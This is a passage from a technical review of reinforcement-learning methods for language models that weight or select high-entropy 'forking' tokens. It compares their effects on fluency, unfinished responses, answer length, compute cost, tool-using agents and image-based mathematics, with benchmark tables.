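The entropy mask leaves out of the update four-fifths of the tokens, which carry most of the spelling, grammar and notation. Wang and colleagues attribute these tokens' low entropy to pretraining and to the need for fluent language. A simulated robot's policy usually has the same entropy at every step, but a language model that has written "equa" must continue with "tion" and must close the brackets it opens.

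Accuracy is a poor test of fluency. When Yu and colleagues randomly replaced confident tokens, the model often reached the right answer anyway, so a solution can contain many small errors and still earn its reward. No study of forking-token methods appears to have measured fluency directly, by scoring readability, counting language switches or asking people to judge the text, so only proxies are available. Direct tests are feasible. DeepSeek's researchers found that reinforcement learning alone made their model's reasoning hard to read and prone to mixing languages, and they later rewarded the model for the share of its words in the target language.

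### Protection or drift

When a response fails, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it, including correctly spelled words and valid notation. The mask leaves confident tokens out of the update, so most of those words and notation are not penalised for the failure.

But the mask doesn't freeze the tokens it excludes, because every token depends on the same weights. Yang and colleagues saw likely tokens shift when they updated only unlikely ones, and Zhao and colleagues measured a similar effect with CreditFilter. In their five-step training runs from three CreditFilter checkpoints, the most uncertain fifth of tokens accounted for only 24 to 36 per cent of the total change in token probabilities. At least 64 per cent therefore fell on tokens that CreditFilter mostly ignores. At two of the three checkpoints, the extra change relative to equal weights was largest in the more confident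 half of each response. These results don't show that the changes did any harm. Average entropy at these checkpoints was also high (1.9 to 3.3 nats), so some tokens in that half may not have been very confident.

Even a small drift would matter. If the model chooses the wrong token at 0.1 per cent of the 3,200 confident positions in a 4,000-token response, the response contains about three errors, and at 0.5 per cent it contains 16. If each position has only one wrong alternative, this increase raises the entropy there from 0.008 to just 0.031 nats, which would hardly show on a plot of average entropy.

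Ordinary training wouldn't reliably repair such slips either. The reward depends only on the final answer, so if a misspelling doesn't affect the answer and is equally common in correct and wrong responses, its rewards and penalties cancel and GRPO doesn't train the model to avoid it. The mask therefore makes little difference to harmless slips, but it also stops GRPO from correcting slips that cause failures.

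A KL penalty towards the original model would more directly keep the trained model's language close to the original's, but Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained without one. Archer applies the penalty to confident tokens. Without it, the model began to repeat itself, which hints that the penalty matters.

### Repetition and perplexity

Repetition is the easiest kind of bad text to count. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and the repetition rate measures how many n-grams recur. In "the list sums to 30 so the list sums to 30", three of the nine three-word runs are repeats. "The list sum at 30 so them numbers is fine" has none, although its grammar is worse. A low rate can therefore rule out loops but not ungrammatical sentences.

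*Reasoning with Exploration* tracked the repetition rate during training. Adding its entropy term to the advantage made responses much longer than with GRPO, but the repetition rate stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring, since longer texts have more room for repetition. An earlier method that rewarded models for using reasoning-like words failed because the models repeated those words without reasoning.

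The paper also prints two responses to a problem about a list of integers that sum to 30, and the less fluent one comes from plain GRPO. In 725 tokens, the GRPO response gives the list 1, 9, 9, 9, 7, treats its sum as correct although it is 35, and drifts into phrases such as "correctly summed properties correctly would sum correctly". The response from the model trained with the entropy term uses 3,023 tokens, works through lists of different lengths and gets the right answer. One chosen example can't establish a difference in fluency, but it shows that a model trained by updating every token can still write badly.

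Perplexity, which Jiang and colleagues measured under the untrained model, is harder to interpret. For a response of *T* tokens, with π₀ as that model's probability for each token given the text before it, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi_0(y_t)\Big)$$

Jiang and colleagues interpret the higher perplexity of SIREN's responses as a sign of diversity, because earlier work found that reinforcement learning lowers perplexity as the model's responses become less varied.

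Bad text raises perplexity too. Take a 1,000-token response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, which gives a perplexity of 1.35. Replacing 20 tokens with stray ones of probability 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 1.61, and so does replacing 89 tokens with sensible but unusual ones of probability 0.1. Perplexity alone therefore can't distinguish garbled text from unusual but sensible text. It would also be very high for the meaningless text that follows an entropy explosion. SIREN's good accuracy makes widespread garbling unlikely, but a smaller loss of fluency could go unnoticed.

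### Rewarding slips in correct answers

Updating every token also puts fluency at risk, because training rewards any slips in a response that reaches the correct answer. In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trace instability in training to about 0.01 per cent of tokens, or roughly one token in every two or three responses of 4,000 tokens. These tokens, which they call spurious, contribute little to the answer but receive the full reward of a correct response.

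Such a small number of tokens can matter because their updates are large. STAPO finds that a token's gradient tends to be larger when its probability is low and when the entropy at its position is low. A stray token at a position where the model is confident meets both conditions. If its probability is 0.001, the gradient on its own logit is about a thousand times as large as that for a neighbouring token with probability 0.999.

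STAPO drops the updates for spurious tokens and rescales the loss over the rest. In tests on Qwen base models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it kept entropy steadier than GRPO, an entropy-based 20 per cent rule and a method called JustRL did. It improved average performance on six mathematics benchmarks by 7.13 per cent. These results cover stability and accuracy, so it is only an inference that the text also became cleaner.

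In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the same problem "positive-credit contamination", in which GRPO-style training reinforces locally wrong tokens from the tail of the distribution because the response as a whole was right. Their method, TACO, adjusts the positive credit these tokens receive.

The entropy mask would also drop most of these tokens, since they occur where the model is confident. But it drops thousands of harmless neighbouring tokens too, whereas STAPO removes only about one token in 10,000. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* argues that some unlikely tokens open new lines of reasoning, so either rule could discard useful ones.

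### Responses that never reach an answer

Some models trained mainly on uncertain tokens fail to finish their responses, and this is the best-documented change in their text. Zhao and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens per response and counted the responses that reached this limit without a boxed final answer. The table gives the percentages for Qwen3-8B-Base after 400 training steps, with one run per row.

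| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 22.5 | 14.8 |
| GRPO | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| DAPO | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Entropy mask, released script | 3.4 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Entropy mask, cut within each response | 5.7 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| CreditFilter | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| CreditFilter without its floor | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| CreditFilter with a hard cut at 20% | 3.3 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
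| CreditFilter with the ranking reversed | 5.4 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| CreditFilter without damping | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.6 |

With the released script, the mask produced more than twice as many responses without an answer as DAPO on AIME 2024, and nearly five times as many on AIME 2025. The version with a cut within each response was much more accurate than DAPO, but a quarter of its AIME 2024 responses had no answer. Of those that had one, 42 per cent were correct.

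Zhao and colleagues suggest that responses get longer because of the closing tokens. Once a model has solved a problem, the tokens that end the reasoning and box the answer have a probability close to 1. DAPO raises that probability slightly with every correct response, and these small updates add up because they all favour finishing. A hard mask removes these updates, so training favours stopping less strongly and the reasoning gets longer.

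The floor in CreditFilter restores part of this signal by raising the weight of the most confident token in a correct response from about 0.001 to 0.1. Wrong responses get no floor, so the method reinforces the endings of correct responses without adding a penalty to the endings of wrong ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments support it only partly. Over three training runs each, CreditFilter left 1.2, 4.6 and 1.7 per cent of responses without an answer on the three tests, compared with 6.4, 12.1 and 9.9 per cent for the hard cut. Removing only the floor raised the share by 0.8 points on MATH500 and 3.4 on AIME 2025, and not at all on AIME 2024. Most of the gap between the two methods must therefore have another cause. One possibility is that the hard cut drops the moderately uncertain tokens just outside the top fifth, while CreditFilter keeps them at reduced weight. These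 may well include the tokens at which the model either concludes or writes "Wait".

Reversing the ranking gives the largest weights to the most confident tokens, which should include the closing ones, but it also left many responses without an answer. That run's entropy had collapsed, so its failures may have had a different cause. Damping, which reduces the reward for correct answers to easy questions, made a bigger difference than the floor. Zhao and colleagues suspect that, with damping, penalties at the forks of failed responses make up more of the update and discourage digressions. They didn't measure whether the closing tokens became less likely.

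DAPO also sometimes fails to stop, but its score doesn't show this. On AIME 2024, 11.6 per cent of its responses gave an answer and then kept going until they hit the length limit, compared with 5.5 per cent for the mask. When responses that hit the limit without answering are included, the two models reached it almost equally often, in 16.2 and 16.4 per cent of cases, but DAPO had usually answered first. The grader takes the last boxed answer, so writing thousands of unnecessary tokens after it doesn't affect the score unless the model boxes something else. GRPO almost always stopped at its answer.

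A few very long responses can also raise the average when most are short. With the mask's rule applied across the whole batch, responses to MATH500 averaged 2,446 tokens, but 6.7 per cent of them reached the length limit. These responses made up more than half of all the text, and the rest averaged only about 1,150 tokens.

### Longer answers as a rival explanation

Methods that target forks also tend to produce longer solutions. Wang and colleagues found longer responses with the mask in all 18 combinations of model and test. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from this extra length, because more steps give a model more room to check its work and try again.

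| Base model | Average tokens, DAPO | Average tokens, mask | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,022 | 5,508 | +37% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,752 | 7,628 | +61% | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,849 | 7,227 | +24% | +4.1 |

Length alone doesn't explain this pattern, since the largest gain in accuracy came with the smallest increase in length. But a larger model may gain more accuracy from each extra token, so the comparison across sizes doesn't rule out that longer answers improve accuracy within each size.

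MCPO, which gives more credit to tokens where the two most likely options are close in probability, produces much longer answers than GRPO. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, report that average answer length rose from 1,208 tokens with GRPO to 3,275 with MCPO on MiniCPM5-2B-Base, and from 1,621 to 3,697 on Qwen3-4B-Base. Across all runs of both methods, average length correlated strongly with accuracy, at 0.87 for MiniCPM and 0.97 for Qwen.

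These correlations arise partly because MCPO's runs were both longer and more accurate than GRPO's. Two such groups can produce a high correlation even if length makes no difference to accuracy within either group, and each method had only three to five runs per model. The individual baseline runs are more informative. Two of the five GRPO runs on MiniCPM averaged only 652 and 831 tokens, although training allowed 10,240. MCPO's gains were largest over those two runs, at 9.5 and 7.6 points. Part of its advantage may therefore come from avoiding a baseline failure in which the model learns to answer too soon.

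MCPO might also work by keeping answers longer. In a failed response, GRPO penalises close calls as much as every other token, and close calls often begin a new step of reasoning. Repeated penalties could teach the model to take fewer steps. MCPO reduces the penalty on close calls, which might preserve those steps. Liu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it. If it is right, holding length fixed would remove part of the real effect along with the confound.

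### Comparisons at equal cost

Longer responses require more compute in both training and use. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 400 steps on the same 16 H100 GPUs took about 145 hours with CreditFilter, compared with 80 with GRPO and 70 with DAPO.

When both methods had trained on about 4.2 billion tokens, CreditFilter scored 85.0 per cent on MATH500, 29.9 on AIME 2024 and 25.0 on AIME 2025, while the extended DAPO run scored 82.9, 25.6 and 20.4. The lead was about half as large as at step 400, mainly because CreditFilter's accuracy was still rising.

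The control that gave CreditFilter's weights to random tokens trained on about 5 billion tokens, 1.7 times DAPO's total, but barely beat DAPO. This is also evidence that the amount of training text isn't the whole explanation.

To account for the compute used at inference, Zhao and colleagues cut off each finished model's responses at a fixed number of tokens and graded the truncated text. Scores are percentages averaged over 32 responses and three late checkpoints (CF is CreditFilter).

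| Tokens allowed | MATH500, CF | MATH500, DAPO | AIME 2024, CF | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2025, CF | AIME 2025, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 77.9 | 82.7 | 16.8 | 24.2 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| About 8,000 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 28.6 | 24.3 | 25.8 | 17.9 |
| About 12,000 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 17.9 |
| 20,480 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 33.4 | 24.3 | 27.7 | 17.9 |

DAPO is the better choice at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, where about 70 per cent of CreditFilter's AIME responses had not reached an answer. At 8,000 tokens and above, CreditFilter is ahead on all three tests. DAPO gains almost nothing from a higher limit because it answers early, after an average of 1,969 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 7,028 for CreditFilter.

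A model that gives short answers can instead use extra tokens to make several attempts. On all three tests, a majority vote over three DAPO responses used more tokens per problem than one CreditFilter response but scored lower, at 85.8, 26.4 and 19.0 per cent. Even a vote over eight DAPO responses scored slightly lower on MATH500 and clearly lower on both AIME sets. So, at least in this pair of runs, CreditFilter's longer responses were a better use of tokens than repeated DAPO attempts.

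The token budget also affects which version of a fork-targeting method scores best. Over three training runs, the hard cut at 20 per cent had slightly higher AIME accuracy than CreditFilter at full length. When only responses that ended within 8,000 tokens counted, CreditFilter led by 27.7 to 22.9 per cent on AIME 2024 and by 22.3 to 19.5 per cent on AIME 2025. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the two were nearly level.

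Comparing models at equal budgets shows which one to use at that budget, but not whether any gain comes from better choices at the forks or from longer reasoning. Separating the two requires an untargeted baseline whose answers are as long as the targeted model's on the same problems. Truncating the longer responses isn't a substitute, because it cuts off solutions before the model finishes them. Comparing only responses of equal length doesn't work either, because length also depends on how hard the problem is for the model.

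Researchers could build a matched baseline by adding a length target to the reward and tuning it until the average lengths agree on each test. They could also hold the targeted model to GRPO's shorter length to see whether its lead survives. Liu and colleagues call for a length-matched GRPO baseline, a run that assigns MCPO's credit at random, and another that uses the same code with the credit rule switched off. Each setting would need several training runs, given how much GRPO's answer length varied between samples of problems. The matched responses would also suit a test of fluency in which readers who don't know which model wrote which solution rate pairs of equal length and correctness.

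## Does it work for agents and for tasks with images?

Most of the evidence on forking tokens comes from models that write one uninterrupted solution. An agent instead alternates between reasoning and actions, such as searching or running code, and the result of each action becomes part of the text it continues from. The reward still arrives only at the end, so GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the agent wrote in the episode, including those in a well-chosen query and those in a later misreading of a page.

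### Where the uncertainty comes from

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured token entropy in one agent that used a search engine and another that used Python. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and it rose more after search results than after Python output. They attribute the rise to the difference between the inserted text and the model's own reasoning. Search results contain varied prose, whereas Python mostly returns definite numbers.

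Such a jump need not mark a choice of strategy, since the agent may only be unsure how to describe an unexpected page. Chance in the environment also affects the outcome. In a solution without tools, the forking values add up on average to *V*(1 − *V*), where *V* is the chance of success at the start. With tools, the same argument gives a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nu_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \omega_k\Big]=V(1-V)$$

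Here ω*ₖ* is the variance in the chance of success due to the *k*-th tool result. Suppose an agent has just sent a query that finds the right page half the time, and the agent succeeds in 80 per cent of cases with the page and 20 per cent without it. The total variance is 0.25, of which the search result accounts for 0.09 and the agent's later tokens for 0.16. These two contributions can't be separated using the entropy after the result.

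ARPO, a method from Dong and colleagues, generates extra continuations after a tool result if entropy has risen far enough above its level at the start of the response. It outperformed algorithms that sample only complete responses, and used half as many tool calls during training.

### AEPO and the branching problem

*Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports a flaw in this scheme. Of ARPO's uncertain tool steps, 56.5 per cent came in runs of two or more, and some runs were six steps long. ARPO therefore kept branching on the same few responses, and with a budget of eight branches per question, 93.4 per cent of branches fell on one to three responses. The paper calls this high-entropy rollout collapse (a rollout is a sampled response). It resembles the clustering of uncertain tokens in tree-structured training on mathematics.

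The group's new method, AEPO, changes the sampling in two ways. It first generates one complete response and compares the entropy at the question with the average entropy after tool results. If the entropy at the question is higher, AEPO allocates more of its sampling budget to fresh responses, and otherwise it allocates more to branches. The adjustment is small at the published settings. With 16 responses per question, a difference of one nat raises the number of fresh responses only from 8 to 8.8.

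The second change penalises branching at successive uncertain steps. AEPO multiplies the branching score by 1 − 0.2*l*, where *l* counts the consecutive branches so far. If the score before the penalty is 0.7 at each step and the threshold is 0.5, the response branches at the first two steps (0.70 and 0.56) but not at the third (0.42). With the penalty, branches could spread over all eight responses, whereas ARPO typically branched from two or three.

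Dong and colleagues also report more varied responses, which formed 62 clusters by meaning, compared with 54 for ARPO. But the responses answered 640 different problems, so the clusters probably reflect subject matter more than different strategies for the same problem.

AEPO also changes the update. Ordinary clipping gives a token no gradient once its importance ratio *r* has passed the upper limit in a correct response. AEPO replaces the clipped ratio with

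$$\frac{1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}{\operatorname{sg}(r)}\,r$$

where sg, the stop-gradient, makes the optimiser treat the *r* in the denominator as a constant. The expression still equals 1 + ε_high, but its gradient is no longer zero. If *r* is 1.6 and the limit is 1.28, DAPO drops the token's update, while AEPO keeps it with a factor of 1.28 instead of the unclipped 1.6. The rule never checks entropy. It applies to any token past the limit with a positive advantage, and these are often uncertain tokens because unlikely ones reach the limit first.

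AEPO scales each token's advantage by its entropy, adding 20 per cent for every standard deviation above the average. This increases both rewards and penalties for uncertain tokens.

### AEPO's gains and two reruns

Dong and colleagues tested AEPO on 14 benchmarks. For the web research tasks, they trained Qwen3 models on only 1,000 examples. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), WebWalkerQA (finding information within websites) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

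| Model and method | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 32.0 | 30.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARPO | 38.8 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AEPO | 45.6 | 38.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 36.9 | 38.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, ARPO | 43.7 | 40.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, AEPO | 47.6 | 44.5 | 11.2 |

The paper's abstract gives 43.0 for the 14B model on WebWalkerQA. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so AEPO's lead over ARPO is seven questions with the 8B model and four with the 14B model. On ten reasoning tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AEPO averaged 60.1, ARPO 58.3 and GRPO 56.5.

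Two other groups could not reproduce the advantage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, trained the same Qwen2.5 model with each method and evaluated each trained model five times. GRPO averaged 38.9 across two AIME sets and three question-answering sets, while ARPO and AEPO both averaged 37.9. In the original results, AEPO had led GRPO by 3.7 points on the same five tests. The rerun searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web, which may have left less to explore.

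*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the other rerun, which used mathematics problems and a code interpreter. AEPO got worse late in training and scored 16.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 33.3 for SimpleTIR, a method that simply filters out badly formatted responses. The test may have been unfavourable to AEPO because training started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, whereas AEPO's usual recipe begins with supervised training on examples of tool use.

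### Rewarding uncertain plans and reactions

Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPLANNER*, trained a research agent that must write an explicit plan before it searches the web. Under GRPO, entropy averaged 0.78 in the planning stage and 0.32 elsewhere, which they interpret as a sign that planning needs more training. Some of this gap is expected, though, because a plan can be worded in many ways while a tool call must follow a fixed format.

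DeepPlanner adds the entropy term from *Reasoning with Exploration* to the advantage, so uncertain tokens get larger rewards and smaller penalties. The term applies to every token, and planning tokens get a larger addition only because they are more uncertain. Before the term is capped, it adds an average of 0.078 for planning tokens and 0.032 for other tokens. DeepPlanner also doubles the advantage of the correct response that used the fewest tools, provided it made at least two tool calls.

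Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained for 48 steps, and accuracy was averaged over seven question-answering sets. GRPO scored 64.4, the entropy term alone 66.5, the doubling alone 64.7 and the full method 67.1. About half of the entropy term's gain comes from Bamboogle, where the agent answered nine more of the 125 questions correctly. Planning entropy fell during training, so the method seems to have made the agent settle on plans sooner, much as the entropy term did in mathematics.

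Cao, Yan and colleagues instead reward uncertainty after tool results. Their method, TAO-RL, enlarges the advantage of the most uncertain fifth of the tokens that follow a tool call. It also filters out questions that the model always or never gets right, and wrong responses in which every tool call failed. On six mathematics tests, ordinary tool training averaged 20.7, the filtering alone 41.6 and the full method 45.4.

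Most of the gain therefore comes from the filtering. The entropy adjustment is small, since a token three standard deviations above the average gets 3 per cent more advantage. A gain of nearly 4 points from such a small change is surprising, and without repeated training runs it could partly be noise. An adjustment ten times as large lowered accuracy on every test.

### Restraining uncertain steps

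In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the average squared gradient on a position's raw scores equals its fork probability (the chance that two draws would give different tokens). Zhao and colleagues used this result as a reason to give uncertain tokens more credit. Wang, Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach, arguing that uncertain choices already get large, noisy updates while confident correct ones get too little reinforcement.

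Their method, entropy-modulated policy gradients (EMPG), works on whole steps, each consisting of some reasoning and an action. It averages the token entropy in each step, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 across the batch, and computes

$$A'_t = A\,\frac{e^{-kH_t}}{\text{batch mean of } e^{-kH}}+\zeta\,e^{-k'H_{t+1}}$$

where *k*, *k*′ and ζ are positive constants. If *k* is 1 and three steps have entropies of 0, 0.5 and 1, the first term multiplies their advantages by 1.52, 0.92 and 0.56. A confident step therefore gets a larger reward in a successful episode and a larger penalty in a failed one.

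The second term is a bonus for actions that leave the agent more certain at the next step. EMPG subtracts the batch average at the end, but the bonus doesn't depend on success, so it could also encourage an agent to be confidently wrong.

The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds, for ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated shopping site).

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with EMPG | DAPO | DAPO with EMPG |
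|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 65.6 | 73.7 | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 58.2 | 60.8 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 74.8 | 78.5 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 65.6 | 69.3 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

EMPG scored higher in all eight comparisons, although success rates rose on some types of household task and fell on others. With the 7B model and GRPO, for instance, success rose from 43.7 to 75.2 per cent on "look" tasks but fell from 88.1 to 74.8 per cent on "clean" tasks. On web research with a 32-billion-parameter model, EMPG raised DAPO's average from 62.0 to 65.3. Using only the step weights gave 63.7, and using only the bonus gave 64.2.

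Wang, Liu and colleagues also examined over 9,000 ALFWorld steps and found that training substantially changed the entropy even of steps that had started with low average entropy, whereas in mathematics the entropy of low-entropy tokens had barely changed. These findings are compatible because a step with low average entropy can still contain a few forking tokens.

Li, Wang and colleagues also favour falling entropy. They had a language model grade tool calls and compared the agent's average entropy in the reasoning before and after each call. With their Qwen3-8B agent, entropy fell by 0.025 nats on average after good calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones. The jump that Dong and colleagues found covers only the first few dozen tokens after a result, so the two findings don't conflict.

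One version of their method, TEPO, gives extra reward to tool calls that are followed by lower entropy, and this reward is proportional to the quality of the final answer. It averaged 42.4 in the rerun described above, 3.5 points more than GRPO and 4.5 more than AEPO. It also made 4.0 tool calls per question, compared with 2.0 for GRPO, so the information from the additional calls may explain part of the gain.

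| Method | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| ARPO | Samples more continuations after uncertain tool results |
| AEPO | Does the same with a limit on successive branches, and enlarges rewards and penalties for uncertain tokens |
| DeepPlanner | Enlarges rewards and reduces penalties for uncertain tokens |
| TAO-RL | Enlarges rewards and penalties for the most uncertain tokens after tool results |
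| EMPG | Reduces rewards and penalties for uncertain steps, and rewards confidence at the next step |
| TEPO | Rewards tool calls that reduce uncertainty |

The only direct comparison of the two approaches, TEPO against AEPO, favours restraint. But an agent could benefit from exploring several queries and still need to become more certain once it has read the results, so the best approach may change during an episode.

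### Changing the image instead of the update

For questions about images, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention*, raise entropy while the model is sampling. Their method, SaEI, works as follows:

1. Sample six responses to the original image and question.
2. Rank the tokens in each response by entropy, discard both the most and the least uncertain, and average the entropy of the rest.
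3. Work out how each pixel value affects that average, and shift every value by 2 or 3 parts in 255 in the direction that raises it.
4. Sample six more responses from the altered image, and apply GRPO to all twelve.

SaEI thus selects tokens of intermediate entropy. The researchers want to leave the pivotal choices in correct responses undisturbed, and they expect little benefit from disturbing words that are nearly fixed. The selected tokens only determine how the image changes. The update still covers every token, so SaEI does not test training on forking tokens alone.

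Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was trained three times with each method, on two sets of illustrated mathematics problems. The last column shows the average score of models trained on MM-Eureka across MathVision (another mathematics test) and HallusionBench (which tests whether a model misreads images).

| Method | MM-Eureka | Geometry3K | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.5 ± 1.6 | 54.0 ± 0.1 | 49.0 |
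| Additive entropy term | 62.8 ± 0.8 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 49.1 |
| KL-Cov | 63.3 ± 4.5 | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 49.5 |
| SaEI | 64.5 ± 1.3 | 56.2 ± 0.5 | 50.5 |

SaEI leads in every comparison, but in several its lead is similar in size to the variation between runs. The additive entropy term, which comes closest of these methods to targeting forking tokens, barely improves on GRPO for MM-Eureka.

An ablation on Geometry3K with eight responses per question gives some support for targeting tokens of middling entropy. GRPO scored 52.5, altering the image to raise the entropy of all tokens gave 53.9, and raising it only for the middling tokens gave 55.0. No variant used only the most uncertain tokens. Random image noise reached 53.4 at its best strength. A uniform entropy bonus reached 53.2 with a coefficient of 0.001 but dropped to 49.2 with 0.005, so the bonus is as hard to tune here as for text.

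### What has been tried outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, agents have been tested on web research, questions that require several searches, simulated shopping and household tasks. In programming, the entropy mask improved results on LiveCodeBench, and TAO-RL also made a small gain, solving 45.3 per cent of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 43.9 per cent for SimpleTIR. The image experiments stay closest to mathematics, since both training sets consist of mathematics problems and only HallusionBench tests something else.

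These agent studies compare their methods with GRPO, DAPO or other agent algorithms, not with the entropy mask, so the claim that a fifth of the tokens is enough remains untested for agents. Their tasks also have short answers or clear goals that a program or another model can check. They don't cover repairs to large software projects, control of a computer through its screen, or open-ended writing, where good responses can differ widely. Work on images has not yet covered charts, scanned documents or video.

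Researchers could test whether uncertainty identifies the steps that matter by giving EMPG's weights to random steps, as Zhao and colleagues gave CreditFilter's weights to random tokens. Replaying the same tool results to several copies of an agent would help separate the effects of the agent's choices from random variation in the environment.
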